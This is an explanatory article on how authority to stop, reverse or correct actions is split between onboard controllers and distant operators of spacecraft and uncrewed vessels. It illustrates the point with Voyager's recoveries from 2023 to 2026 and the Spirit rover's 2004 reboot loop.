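# Who can undo what: dividing rollback authority between autonomous spacecraft and vessels and their distant operators

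## What can be undone from a distance, and how long it takes

Rollback authority over a distant craft is the power to stop, reverse or revise what the craft does. Two parties can hold this power on a spacecraft or an uncrewed vessel: the onboard controller (the computers and software that run the craft from moment to moment) and the remote operators (the people on Earth or ashore who hold command authority over it, whom spacecraft engineers call "the ground"). Designers have to divide the power between them before departure, because operators receive information from the craft late and their commands take more time to reach it. After a series of planned commands turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth in July 2023, the correcting command took 18.5 hours to reach the spacecraft, and the operators waited 37 hours to learn whether it had worked, according to NASA's *Mission Update*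 (2023).

Neither the onboard controller nor the distant operators can sensibly hold all the rollback authority. The controller reacts within seconds, but only to conditions that somebody foresaw and wrote into its software. Operators can work out unforeseen faults using archived data, design documents and often a test copy of the craft, but this may take hours or months. Standards grade craft by levels of autonomy, which usefully summarize how much a craft does alone but don't specify who can reverse a particular action once it has begun. That depends on the action, what undoing it would mean, and the total delay, which designers can estimate beforehand.

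### Four things that "undo" can mean

Rollback in the narrow sense, the closest equivalent of a desktop computer's undo key, returns a system to an earlier recorded state, such as a previous software version or set of parameters. It requires a copy of the old state, either on board or on the ground, from where operators can send it again. Designers usually keep one copy where no mistake can alter it. NASA's *Chapter 11*, a primer on onboard systems, describes a minimal set of emergency instructions in read-only memory, where a runaway program cannot overwrite them. On Magellan, which mapped Venus, these instructions fitted into one kilobyte. The fuller routines sit in ordinary memory that operators can update in flight. Rollback restores only the recorded state. If a wrong parameter kept a thruster firing for an hour, restoring the old value may take only an instant, but it does not recover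 the propellant.

Operators can also cancel a command that the craft has not yet carried out. Much of what a spacecraft does comes from command sequences, which are lists of timed or conditional commands sent up in advance and stored. *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (Cancro, 2010) gives two weeks as the usual scheduling period; APL is the Johns Hopkins laboratory that built several of NASA's science craft. Stored commands with late start times are the easiest to take back, while a command that starts on arrival can't be taken back at all, because the cancellation can't overtake it. If operators spot a typing error and send a correction ten minutes after the original command, the correction arrives ten minutes after it too, and helps only if the faulty command is still waiting in memory. That delay is the same whether the craft is circling the Moon or leaving the solar system, provided that the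 link stays open and the operators notice the mistake without needing a report from the craft.

Cancelling is also risky. *Command Errors*, a set of notes on how ground systems check commands before sending them, lists the unintended deletion of a sequence among the mistakes that onboard protection cannot catch.

Compensation is a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one without restoring the original state. A second engine burn can correct the first by bringing the craft back close to its planned trajectory, but it leaves less propellant than planned. Each compensation uses up a limited supply, so a craft can make only so many. Compensation also works only while there is still an opportunity to act. A probe that flies past a moon with its camera off may be unable to return, even if it has plenty of propellant.

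The remaining sense of "undo" is taking back control. An override is a command from an operator that replaces or stops what the onboard controller is doing. For a ship, it might mean taking over the steering from a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the vessel where people control or supervise some or all of its functions. Spacecraft operators on the ground commonly have a more limited form of override, a software switch for each automatic response, which they can set to "off" when the response would do harm. An override changes who decides next but doesn't reverse anything that has already happened.

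An irreversible action is one whose effect no later command can remove, and the four kinds of undo fail against it in different ways. Once propellant has burned, it is too late to cancel the burn, and restoring an earlier record won't refill the tank, but the craft can still compensate with whatever propellant is left. Many underwater vehicles carry ballast that they drop in an emergency to float up. No command can pick it up again, so the vehicle stays light until a crew recovers it and fits another weight. After contact with a surface or another vessel, a craft that still works may be able to compensate in part by backing away, but the dent or disturbed ground remains. After a destructive impact, there is no craft left to command. Ordinary operations can be irreversible too. NASA notes that the long boom that holds a magnetometer away from the spacecraft's own electrical currents cannot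 retract once it has deployed.

### What the craft does before anyone answers

Fault protection is the onboard software and hardware that detects faults and responds without asking the operators. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how it works at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. A monitor compares a measurement with a preset limit and counts consecutive violations. When the count passes a threshold, a matching response issues a preprogrammed set of commands. The counting keeps a momentary glitch from triggering a drastic reaction. APL implemented the same idea with if-then rules, using 64 on its ACE solar observatory in 1997 and 259 on the comet probe CONTOUR in 2002. Cancro reports that from the second generation of these systems onward, operators could rewrite the rules by command after launch. This let them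 influence reactions they could never supervise individually. Cancro also reports that the rules' growing complexity made them harder to review and slower to test.

JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) reserves automatic onboard responses for faults that ground operators cannot practically handle, or that need action within two weeks of detection. Ground operators handle all other faults, and in every case they diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operations.

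JPL set stricter rules for actions that cannot be undone. If one faulty sensor could trigger an irreversible hardware swap or a large use of expendables, designers must provide independent detections, and the response starts only if they agree. To keep the design simple, JPL does not require onboard protection to guard against operator errors, or usually against design errors, so the spacecraft may carry out a bad command from the ground unchecked. During a critical event such as entry into orbit, the usual priorities reverse, and completing the event ranks above the safety of the spacecraft, because a probe that shuts itself down to stay safe could miss its only chance to brake.

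Most serious responses end in safe mode, a stable configuration in which the craft stops normal work and waits for instructions. It switches off nonessential equipment, adopts an attitude that keeps temperatures tolerable, sets up a radio link and terminates the running sequence. JPL wanted a craft to be able to stay in this state for at least two weeks, and where the aims conflict it ranked safe hardware first, then the uplink, then the downlink. Ranking the uplink above the downlink matters for authority because operators can still command a craft that cannot transmit, although they cannot see the results. If the craft can transmit but not receive, they can only monitor it. The craft does not restart a terminated routine sequence by itself, and any observations in it are lost unless the opportunity recurs, so safe mode is not a rollback. The counterpart for vessels is the fallback state,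 which a vessel enters when it can no longer operate as planned. The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships formally defines this state.

A watchdog timer restarts a computer when its software hangs. The running program has to reset the timer at short intervals, and the computer restarts if the timer runs out. A restart clears working memory, but a fault in stored data remains and can hang the computer again.

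The command-loss timer handles cases where the craft is healthy enough to run but no command gets through. Each command restarts the countdown, typically from several days or a week. If it reaches zero, the software acts as if the receiving equipment had failed and starts to swap units and change the craft's orientation. On the Saturn orbiter Cassini, Morgan writes, the response first put the craft in safe mode and paused for 15 hours so that the ground could try the new configuration, then made a series of radio swaps five to seven hours apart. Other fault responses eventually disable themselves so that a false alarm cannot cause an endless loop, but this one repeats until a command gets through, because operators cannot exercise any authority without a working uplink.

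Designers commonly require two separate commands for hazardous actions, such as firing an explosive bolt. The "arm" command readies the circuit, and a "disarm" command reverses it. The "fire" command triggers the action only if the circuit is armed, so one mistaken or garbled command is not enough to cause a permanent change. Operators who want to confirm that the circuit is armed before sending "fire" have to wait for the craft's report, which can take a long time when the craft is far from Earth.

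### How long an undo takes

Suppose something goes wrong on the craft at time zero. The news has to wait for a contact window, a period in which a link between craft and operators exists at all, and then travel to them. They have to notice it, understand it and agree on a remedy, and the remedy has to travel back. Write *t* for the one-way signal time (in space, the one-way light time), *w* for the total wait for contact, in both directions, and *d* for the time to decide. An undo ordered by the operators then takes effect no sooner than

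**2*t* + *w* + *d***

after the event. It is a minimum: antennas and rudders take time to move, and messages sometimes need repeating. If the harm becomes permanent at time *H*, the operators' power to undo is real only when *H* is greater than that sum.

Morgan gives an example that fails this test by a wide margin. If a valve on Cassini had failed to close after raising the pressure in the propellant tanks, the pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the measurement reached Earth, well over an hour away by radio. Here *H* is shorter than *t* alone, so even an instant decision would have come too late. Operators can also be powerless in a slower failure, if the harm becomes permanent after the news reaches them but before a remedy can reach the craft.

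If the onboard controller must wait for remote approval before it acts, each approval requires the same round trip as an undo. The request waits for a communication window and travels to the operators, who decide and send back an answer. Each approval therefore takes 2*t* + *w* + *d*, whether or not anything was wrong with the proposed action, and *n* approvals in a row take *n* times as long. An undo causes that delay only when something needs undoing. If one action in a hundred is a mistake, requiring approval for all hundred causes a hundred delays, while undoing the mistake causes one.

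That comparison assumes the mistake can be corrected. If it cannot, a remote check is useful only before the craft acts, and only if the craft can wait safely for an answer, as a vehicle parked on a plain can but a descending lander cannot.

With *w* and *d* at zero, signal time alone sets these floors:

| Craft and link | One-way signal time *t* | Fastest possible undo, 2*t* | Ten approvals in a row |
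|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, by geostationary satellite | 0.24 s | 0.48 s | 4.8 s |
| Underwater vehicle 10 km away, by sound | 6.7 s | 13.3 s | 2.2 min |
| Spacecraft at the Moon | 1.3 s | 2.6 s | 26 s |
| Mars at its nearest (about 55 million km) | 3.1 min | 6.1 min | 1 h |
| Mars at its farthest (about 400 million km) | 22 min | 44 min | 7.4 h |
| Voyager 1 at one light-day | 24 h | 48 h | 20 days |

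The ship's figure follows from the signal's path, up to a satellite about 35,800 km above the equator and back down. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres a second, so a signal takes five times as long to reach an underwater vehicle 10 km away as it does to reach a spacecraft orbiting the Moon. NASA's *Mission Status* gives 18 November 2026 as the date Voyager 1 reaches 25.9 billion km, the distance in the last row.

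Near Earth, real delays are much longer than these floors because *w* and *d* are far larger. A ship making 10 knots, about 5 metres a second, moves two and a half metres during the satellite round trip. If the person ashore needs half a minute to see an alarm, look at the radar picture and choose a turn, the ship moves another 150 metres.

Gaps in contact can delay a rollback longer than signal travel time does. Radio reaches a satellite in low orbit in a few thousandths of a second, but only while the satellite is above a ground station's horizon. *Fault Management in Small Satellites*, by McDonald and Lightsey, describes ARMADILLO, a small research satellite launched in June 2019. Its operators first made contact with it in January 2022, so for two and a half years they could not undo anything on board. It fell out of orbit that September.

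Deciding what to send also takes time, partly by design. For Lunar Flashlight, a small lunar probe that Georgia Tech prepared to operate, McDonald and Lightsey describe one engineer who tests the command sequences on a replica, a mission planner who gives the final go or no-go, and another engineer who sends the commands. These steps all add to *d*, but they exist to catch mistakes before transmission. When a fault is unfamiliar, *d* can exceed all the other delays, even at the edge of the solar system. Voyager 1 stopped returning usable data in November 2023 and resumed normal science operations only by June 2024, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*. The repair took some seven months, compared with about two days for a signal's round trip.

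This helps explain JPL's two-week threshold. Signals to its most distant craft took hours in 1995, so nearly all of the two weeks was an allowance for *w* and *d*. The pauses in Cassini's command-loss response follow the same reasoning, since 15 hours is several times the round trip to Saturn.

Operators can make some decisions in advance. *Command Errors* recommends validating a command file exhaustively once and then reusing it with lighter checks, as long as everyone knows the conditions under which it is safe. Operators can also review two weeks of commands together in a stored sequence, so they face the delay only once. But they have to approve those commands based on a forecast of the craft's state when each one comes due, so they plan for the longest duration or the poorest performance of each action, which is safe but wastes a good deal of the spacecraft's time.

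More checking does not always make a bad command less likely. Cautious automatic checks produce many false alarms, and people learn to dismiss familiar warnings. *Command Errors* gives an example from a software upgrade on the Mars rover Curiosity. Warnings that a sequence was written for the wrong software version had been false alarms until the rover switched versions, when the same warnings became correct.

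### Who, on what information, how fast, and at what loss

The same few questions can be used to compare cases as different as a probe beyond the planets and a drone boat in harbour. The most obvious is who could act, which formal authority does not reliably show. In July 2023, Voyager 2's controllers had the authority to command it but could not reach it because its antenna pointed away from Earth. An onboard controller may be able to stop an action but have no rule requiring it to.

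The operators and the onboard controller also have different information when they decide. The operators' data is always at least *t* old and often much older, but they can compare hundreds of measurements with years of records. The onboard controller has fresh readings, but only from a limited set of sensors, and the failure may be in those sensors.

Comparing the sum of *t*, *w* and *d* with *H* shows whether the undo arrived in time. *H* is the hardest of the four to determine, because people often learn when the harm became permanent only from the investigation.

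Even successful rescues should be checked for permanent losses. A spacecraft that is working again may have less propellant than before, a dead instrument, or missing data from an encounter.

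## Voyager 1 and 2: correcting spacecraft up to a light-day away

NASA launched Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 in 1977 to fly past Jupiter and Saturn. Both have since left the heliosphere, the bubble of particles and magnetic fields around the Sun, and a team at JPL still operates them. Between July 2023 and December 2026 the team dealt with a mispointed antenna, a failed memory chip, an unplanned change of transmitter and a steady loss of power, and made a risky attempt to revive old thrusters. A signal took 18.5 hours to reach Voyager 2 at the start of that period and 24 hours to reach Voyager 1 at the end.

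Several of these episodes stem from a shortage of power. Each probe draws its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium. Howell (2026), in *NASA's Voyager 1 probe bounces back from communications glitch in interstellar space*, reports that the supply was 470 watts at launch and falls by about 4 watts a year. By late 2024 the team had turned off everything it considered nonessential except the last science instruments.

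### Voyager 2's antenna and a reset fixed by the calendar

On 21 July 2023, operators sent commands that mispointed Voyager 2's antenna by 2 degrees. The spacecraft was 19.9 billion km away, so the centre of its radio beam missed Earth by about 700 million km, more than four times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Its data no longer reached the Deep Space Network, NASA's large antennas at three sites around the globe for communicating with distant spacecraft. The mistake also cut off the channel that the operators would normally have used to correct it.

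Voyager 2 already had a way to recover without contact from Earth. Several times a year, its software resets the spacecraft's orientation to keep the antenna pointing at Earth. According to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), the next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the faulty commands. It would happen on that date even if the operators had not noticed the error, worked out its cause or regained contact. A command-loss timer, by contrast, acts only after a long period without commands.

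A scheduled reset is a good remedy for operator error because it works without detecting the error. Software cannot easily tell a mistaken turn from an intended one, since both arrive as valid commands. The reset returns the antenna to a direction that is almost always right for a probe with no more planets to visit. However, a faulty sequence that also changed the reset's date or target direction would defeat it. The reset also corrects only the orientation, so it could not repair a damaged computer, for example. And if the operators make their mistake the day after a reset, they have to wait almost the whole interval for the next one, so the spacecraft must be able to survive that long by itself. Voyager 2 could survive the wait; JPL expected it to stay on its planned course during the silence, and it had no encounter to miss.

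The team still tried to shorten the wait. By 1 August, the Deep Space Network had used several antennas together to detect Voyager 2's carrier signal, the radio wave that carries its data. The signal was too faint to extract any data, but it showed that the probe was still operating. The network's site in Canberra, Australia, then sent what JPL called a "shout", a command to turn the antenna back towards Earth, transmitted with enough power for the misaligned antenna to pick it up.

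JPL had warned that the attempt might fail, in which case the team would wait for the scheduled reset in October. Because that reset was still in place, the operators could risk sending a command that might not get through. After the 37-hour wait for a reply, data began to arrive again on 4 August, two weeks after the error and 72 days before the reset. The Voyagers send most of their science data straight to Earth without recording it, so most of what Voyager 2 measured in those two weeks is gone.

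The shout also depended on Deep Space Station 43, a 70-metre antenna in Canberra. NASA said in 2025 that it is the only dish powerful enough to send commands to either Voyager. A planned upgrade was to keep it out of service from May 2025 until February 2026, apart from brief periods in August and December. If the operators had mispointed the spacecraft just before that closure, they might have been unable to shout for months, but the onboard reset would have taken place as usual.

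### Moving code out of a failed chip

On 14 November 2023 Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data. The operators could tell that it still received their commands, but they had almost no way to see what those commands did. The fault was in the flight data subsystem, one of three onboard computers, which packages measurements before they go to the transmitter. Engineers usually start diagnosing a faulty computer by reading its status reports, but this computer prepared those reports for the whole spacecraft.

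On 1 March 2024 the team sent a command, which it called a "poke", that prompted the computer to try different sequences in its software in case one bypassed a corrupted section. Two days later, part of the unreadable data stream changed. The new signal was also in an unusual format, but an engineer at the Deep Space Network decoded it, and by 10 March the team knew that the signal contained a copy of the computer's entire memory. The team could compare this copy with one received before the fault.

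The comparison showed that about 3% of the memory was corrupt. The team traced the damage to a single chip, which held some of the computer's software. NASA could not establish why the chip had failed. An energetic particle from space may have hit it, or it may have worn out after 46 years.

A strict rollback would have returned the old code to its original location, where the same dead chip would have corrupted it again. The engineers had to put the code somewhere else. No single free space could hold all of it, so they divided it into sections and stored these in different parts of the memory. They then adjusted the sections to keep them working together and updated references to the old location elsewhere in the software.

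The team first moved the code that packages engineering data, on 18 April. The reply of 20 April showed that the change had worked. For the first time in five months, the team could check the spacecraft's health, and they could now watch the effects of each further change. On 17 May they sent commands for the spacecraft to start returning science data again. Two of the four instruments then in use returned to normal at once, but the other two needed more work, and all four were sending usable data in June. The engineers still had to resynchronise the timekeeping software of the three onboard computers, which carry out commands at set times, and do maintenance on a tape recorder.

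The repair was a compensation, since the chip remains dead and the software performs its old function from new locations. But the team could hardly have managed it without a record of the earlier state, which a rollback also needs. They were also fortunate to have no deadline. The antenna stayed pointed at Earth and the spacecraft stayed stable, so they could take more than five weeks between identifying the memory copy and sending the first relocated code. Working at this pace meant losing several more months of observations.

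### A heater command that changed the radio

In October 2024 an ordinary command set off a chain of automatic responses on Voyager 1, and the operators learned of each one too late to influence it. On 16 October they sent a command to turn on a heater. They calculated that the spacecraft had ample power for it, but the heater triggered fault protection. They discovered this on 18 October, when the Deep Space Network could not find Voyager 1's signal.

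According to NASA, the team guessed correctly that fault protection had lowered the data rate of Voyager 1's main transmitter, called the X-band transmitter after its frequency range. The lower rate saves power but changes the signal that the ground antennas have to look for. The team found the signal later that day, but on 19 October it appeared to stop altogether. The team suspected that fault protection had acted twice more, turning off the X-band transmitter and turning on the weaker S-band transmitter, which Voyager 1 had not used to communicate with Earth since 1981. Nobody was certain that an S-band signal would be detectable from such a distance, but the network's engineers found it.

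The underlying reason emerged in November. Fault protection had always responded to a power shortage by turning off equipment that the spacecraft could fly without. But over the previous five years, the operators had turned off nearly all such equipment to keep the instruments running. NASA explained that fault protection therefore turned off the transmitter, which was the operators' main source of information about the spacecraft. Each of the operators' earlier shutdowns had been sensible by itself, but together they had changed what fault protection would do.

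The operators had the authority to turn the X-band transmitter back on straight away, but decided against it because they did not yet know what had triggered the response, and the more powerful transmitter might have triggered it again. Instead they sent a command on 22 October to confirm that the S-band transmitter was working, and established contact through it on 24 October. They restored the X-band transmitter in early November and resumed collecting data from all four instruments in the week of 18 November. They then worked through the remaining settings, including the synchronisation of the three computers, to return Voyager 1 to its state before the heater command. The restoration was nearly complete, but the mission went without science data for about a month, of which signal travel time accounted for only a few days.

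The margin for such mistakes had become very small, and the engineers were measuring power in fractions of a watt. The team uses computer models to predict how much power each heater and instrument will draw, but old components do not always behave as predicted. No check on the ground could guarantee that a command was harmless, because nobody knew the exact state of the equipment it would switch on.

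### Heaters against an automatic firing

By early 2025 Voyager 1 was at risk of losing control of its roll, the rotation that keeps its star tracker on a guide star. The primary roll thrusters had stopped working in 2004, after two small heaters inside them lost power. Engineers judged the heaters beyond repair and relied on the backup thrusters, which were working well. Two decades later, residue was building up in the backup thrusters' fuel tubes, and the team thought the tubes might clog completely by autumn 2025.

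The engineers re-examined the old failure and began to suspect that a disturbance in the power circuits had in effect flipped a switch to the wrong position. If so, a command could flip it back. But the procedure was dangerous because the team had to turn on the dormant roll thrusters before trying to restart their heaters. If the star tracker drifted too far from its guide star in the meantime, Voyager 1's software would fire the thrusters automatically. NASA said that firing them with the heaters off could cause a small explosion.

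The operators' commands therefore had to bring the heaters back before the spacecraft drifted to its limit, when the attitude control software would fire the thrusters. The operators could not intervene in time, because a command to stop would arrive about two days after an explosion. The one-way light time did not affect whether the heaters came back soon enough, because the drift and the heaters' response both took place on board without further input from Earth.

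The operators could not make an undo command arrive faster, so they postponed the point at which one would be needed. Before the attempt, they had the star tracker pointed as precisely as possible, because a tracker that starts close to its guide star has further to drift before the thrusters fire.

On 20 March 2025 the team watched data arrive from events almost a day old, so if the repair attempt had gone wrong, the spacecraft might already have been in danger. Within 20 minutes they saw the temperature of the thruster heaters rise sharply and knew that the repair had worked.

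The team took the risk while the backup thrusters were still running partly because the Canberra antenna was due to close on 4 May. If they had waited, the backup thrusters might have clogged while nobody could send a command. The attempt in March briefly endangered the spacecraft, but the operators could still have responded to most possible results other than an explosion. Without the attempt, they would have gone into the closure with a single set of roll thrusters that was already clogging.

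### Shutting equipment down and keeping a way back

On 27 February 2026, Voyager 1's power fell unexpectedly during a routine roll. A further drop could have triggered the undervoltage response, the part of fault protection that turns off components when power runs too low, leaving the team with a long, risky recovery. The team decided to act before this could happen (NASA, 2026). On 17 April it sent commands to shut down the Low-energy Charged Particles experiment (LECP), which had measured ions, electrons and cosmic rays almost without interruption since 1977.

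The operators were again trying to act before an automatic response, though this time they had longer. If they moved first, they could choose what to lose, whereas fault protection would follow its stored rules, which in 2024 had led it to turn off the main transmitter. The operators had made most of their choice years earlier, when the science and engineering teams agreed on the order in which to shut off parts of the spacecraft. The LECP was next on the list for Voyager 1. The agreement shortened the deliberation, but the commands still needed about 23 hours to arrive and the shutdown took another three and a quarter hours, so the operators could not see it finish until about two days after sending the commands.

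The operators left one part of the instrument running, a small motor that turns its sensor to scan in all directions. The motor uses 0.5 watts, and NASA said that keeping it on gives the team its best chance of restarting the instrument if it ever finds spare power. Half a watt is significant on a spacecraft that loses 4 watts a year, since it equals about six weeks of the decline. The operators used that power so that they might later reverse the shutdown, although they had no date for a restart and no assurance that it would work.

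Operators can always follow an "off" command with an "on" command, but a device that has grown cold after decades in space may not start again. The Voyager team faced this problem in August 2024, when it needed to switch Voyager 1 to a different set of thrusters. The fuel tubes in the active set had narrowed from 0.25 mm to 0.035 mm, about half the width of a human hair. The replacement thrusters were so cold that using them could have damaged them, and the spacecraft lacked the power to run the heaters that would warm them. Turning off a science instrument temporarily would have freed enough power, but NASA reported that the engineers rejected this because the instrument might not have come back on. Instead, they turned off one of the main heaters for up to an hour, after determining that this was safe, and confirmed on 27 August that the replacement thrusters were working.

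Old hardware can also do better than expected. When the team turned off some instruments' heaters to save power, the instruments kept working at temperatures lower than anyone had tested them at. The roll thrusters worked again after engineers had considered them dead for two decades. These cases suggest that nobody can reliably predict which shutdowns on the Voyagers are reversible. This is a good reason to use half a watt to keep the option of reversing a shutdown, and to avoid an unnecessary shutdown even when it would be brief.

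The LECP shutdown gained time for a larger power saving that the team nicknamed the "Big Bang". On each spacecraft, engineers would turn off three powered devices and turn on three lower-power alternatives. All six help keep the spacecraft warm enough to operate. The team had to make all three swaps at once, because only the full set would both reduce the power demand and distribute the heat properly. It therefore could not follow the normal safeguard of working in small steps, changing one device and waiting two days for the result before deciding about the next.

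As a substitute, the team tried the whole exchange first on Voyager 2, which was the safer test subject because it had slightly more power to spare and was closer to Earth. The exchange succeeded in the summer of 2026, and NASA expected it to keep Voyager 2's three instruments running for at least another year. Without it, the team would have had to turn one off before the end of 2026. About six weeks later, in early September, the team carried out the same exchange on Voyager 1, so it would not have to turn off another instrument there as early as summer 2027.

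Trying the exchange on Voyager 1 first did not make it reversible on Voyager 2, but it gave the team evidence from real hardware of the same age before they risked Voyager 2, which had less margin. The evidence was good but incomplete, because different parts had failed or worn out on each spacecraft and the twins were no longer identical.

NASA said in April that a successful exchange might allow Voyager 1's LECP to be turned back on. That had not happened by late November 2026, when Antena 3's *Voyager 1, în pericol* (2026), a Romanian account of CNN's reporting, listed only two working instruments on the spacecraft.

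### A silence that ended by itself, and a loss of data that did not

The Deep Space Network detected no signal from Voyager 1 at two scheduled times, 24 hours apart, on 18 and 19 October 2026. The signal was back on 20 October, before the operators had sent any troubleshooting command, so whatever ended the silence happened on board.

The operators could hardly have acted sooner than the spacecraft did. A command sent as soon as the first contact failed, with no time for diagnosis, would have taken almost 24 hours to reach Voyager 1. It would have arrived at about the time the spacecraft sent the signal that the antennas picked up on 20 October, which also took almost 24 hours to reach Earth.

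By 29 October the team knew that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that their backups had turned on. Fault protection makes this swap when the computers detect a problem with the active thrusters. The team did not know what had gone wrong with the thrusters or what had caused the loss of communication. JPL's mission manager, Kareem Badaruddin, said that the team had never seen the spacecraft do something like this. JPL did not claim that the swap restored communication, though the timing would fit.

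A second, more persistent problem appeared on 14 November, exactly three years after the 2023 memory failure. An antenna in Canberra received Voyager 1's carrier signal but no science or engineering data. Project manager Suzanne Dodd described the carrier as very strong but said, "We currently don't have a frame sync", according to Jagran Josh's *Why did NASA Voyager 1 Spacecraft Stop Sending Science Data* (2026). A frame sync is a lock on the repeating pattern that marks where each block of data begins. Without it, a receiver cannot sort the incoming signal into measurements.

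The bare carrier still indicated that the computer controlling the spacecraft's attitude was keeping the antenna pointed at Earth, and that the transmitting equipment worked. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reported that NASA suspected a separate computer, the one that gathers and formats the data. That description fits the flight data subsystem, which some news reports named as the source of the trouble, but NASA had not confirmed this, according to Antena 3. NASA also had not determined whether the failure was connected with the silence in October. It expected that finding the cause could take weeks or longer.

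Voyager 1 crossed the one-light-day mark in this condition. NASA had calculated the moment as 5:16:07 a.m. Eastern time on 18 November, according to Greenwood's (2026) *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*. The team could confirm the crossing only the next day, when a signal from that distance arrived, and did so using the carrier signal and its trajectory calculations. An exchange with Voyager 1 now took three hours longer than during the 2024 repair. AP's *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away* reports that Voyager 2 will not be that far away until 2035.

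On 27 November NASA said only that its team was working to diagnose the issue, and it pointed to the successful recovery of 2024. Tangermann, writing on 2 December, found no further progress. The engineers are better placed than in 2023 because they now have a tested way to obtain a copy of the memory and move code off a dead chip. Whether this method applies depends on the diagnosis, which they had not yet made. If a second memory chip has failed, they would also have less free memory than in 2024, because the code they moved then now takes up some of it.

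## Spirit in 2004: stopping a rover that kept restarting itself

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars in January 2004 for a planned 90 sols of work (a sol is a Martian day of 24 hours 37 minutes). On 21 January, its 18th sol, it stopped sending usable data. A fault was making the onboard computer restart, and each restart set up the conditions for the next. The Voyager team could take months over a repair, but Spirit's operators had less time because the rover ran on sunlight and batteries, and the fault kept it switched on overnight. Operators at JPL regained control on sol 21. Reeves, who led the rovers' flight software team, and Neilson, who led the work on their fault protection, reconstruct the episode in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*.

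A restart is the most literal form of rollback, because the computer reloads its software from a stored copy and returns to an earlier state. Reeves told Rayl (2004) that in many cases this fixes the problem completely. It did not fix Spirit, because the problem was in the flash memory, which held the rover's data files and keeps its contents without power.

### How old files used up the memory

Each time Spirit's computer started, the software read every directory in flash and used working memory to build a map of the files. Because of a design flaw in the commercial file-system software, deleting a file freed its space in flash but left its entry in the directory, and the map needed memory for that entry too. Deleting files therefore did not shrink the map, whose size depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held.

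The map began with 256 kilobytes of memory. A wrong setting let it take more, without limit, from the computer's free memory, which was normally over four megabytes. On the morning of sol 18, a test of a mirror motor created many new files, and the file system requested another block of memory when none was left. A second wrong setting made the memory manager silently suspend the program that was creating the file. It should have reported an error, so that only the attempt to create the file failed. A health monitor found the suspended program, classed this as a severe error and forced a restart, much as a watchdog timer does when software hangs.

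The restarted software read the same directories, built the same map and used up the same memory, so the next attempt to create a file triggered another restart. Spirit restarted three times on sol 18 and was probably in a continuous loop by early on sol 19. The computer restarted more than 130 times before the operators regained control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*.

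Spirit stored two copies of its flight software, and its boot logic alternated between them in case one was damaged. Both copies read the same flash directories, so switching between them did not stop the restarts. But once the engineers knew that both copies were failing in the same way, they could rule out a corrupted program.

The designers had also allowed for an error that recurs during startup. When that happens, the software waits 15 minutes before restarting, then another 15, then an hour, and repeats the pattern. The pauses were meant to give operators time to intervene, but only the hour-long one let them see what the rover was doing and respond before the next restart. Greco and Snyder's *Operational Modification of the Mars Exploration Rovers Flight Software* gives 10 minutes as the average one-way light time to Mars, and at least 30 minutes for operators to see an event, decide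 and have a command take effect. During the shorter pauses, they could only send commands blind and hope that they arrived at a good moment.

### Why it stayed awake, and why commands failed

Spirit was supposed to switch itself off at about 15:30 local time each afternoon to save its batteries. The shutdown software first had to get a lock that allows only one program at a time to use the file system, but the suspended program still held it. Because the shutdown software had no time limit, it waited indefinitely while the electronics drew power.

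On sol 20 the operators commanded a shutdown, and the rover's signal ended at the expected time. Fifty minutes later they requested a "beep", a short radio signal that carries no data. The beep arrived, which showed that the rover was still on. Spirit had started to shut down, then stalled at the lock.

Other commands never took effect because a restart interrupted their reception, or because Earth had already set below the Martian horizon. The restarts also changed the rate at which operators had to transmit. After an unexpected restart, the software had no record of which way the movable high-gain antenna was pointing. The next time it tried to use that antenna, fault protection abandoned the session and switched the rover to an emergency command rate of about 8 bits per second. On sol 19 the team finally received a beep in response to a command sent at that rate.

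The operators could still save a little power without getting a command through to Spirit. They had the relay orbiters turn off their beacons so that the rover's radio would not try to transmit to them overnight. During the night, an onboard response to low power attempted another shutdown, which stalled like the others. Before dawn, a protective circuit in the battery charger disconnected the batteries, and the electronics finally went off. The circuit did not depend on the flight software, so the lock could not stop it. Sunlight on the solar panels restarted the rover at 8:57 on sol 21.

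### A command that did not need the file system

That morning, the operators repeatedly sent a command to put Spirit into what they called "crippled mode". The rover's hardware decodes this command without help from the flight software and sets a few bits in a register, a small store that the software checks as it starts. If the bits are set, the software creates an empty file system in working memory instead of using the one in flash. The new file system has the same name, so other programs can use it without changes. Because it had no old directories to map, Spirit's software could start normally.

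A recovery command has to work at a lower level than the fault and use only parts of the system that still function. The operators could not rely on an ordinary command to delete the surplus files, because deletion needs the file system, which the suspended program had locked. The software also had to check for the crippled-mode bits before mapping the flash, because mapping it would have used up the memory. Crippled mode still needed a working receiver and enough working software to read the register, so it would not have rescued a rover with damaged startup code. The software read the bits only at startup, so the command could not interrupt a running program.

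At 12:20 on sol 21, the team commanded a 24-hour shutdown and then requested two beeps. Neither arrived, which confirmed the rover was off. Regaining control had taken three sols, nearly all spent on diagnosis and waiting for chances to communicate. Reeves and Neilson write that the mission might well have been lost without crippled mode, an idea that came from the earlier Mars Pathfinder project.

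The register lost its contents whenever the power went off, so the operators had to send the command again every morning. On sol 27 they deleted many obsolete files and their directories. Spaceflight Now's *Thousands of files deleted on Spirit to fix computer trouble* reports that many of the files dated from the cruise to Mars. The operators had to remove whole directories to release the memory that deleted files still occupied in the map. Spirit then started in its normal mode without returning to the loop.

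The failed file operations and restarts had corrupted some of the remaining data, so the team decided to erase the flash completely. Spirit first transmitted priority data to Earth, according to SpaceNews. On sol 32 a command sequence erased the flash in small pieces and checked both stored copies of the flight software after each piece. The sequence would have stopped if it detected damage, and the team had put another copy in working memory as a backup. Spirit resumed normal science on sol 33 with an empty file system.

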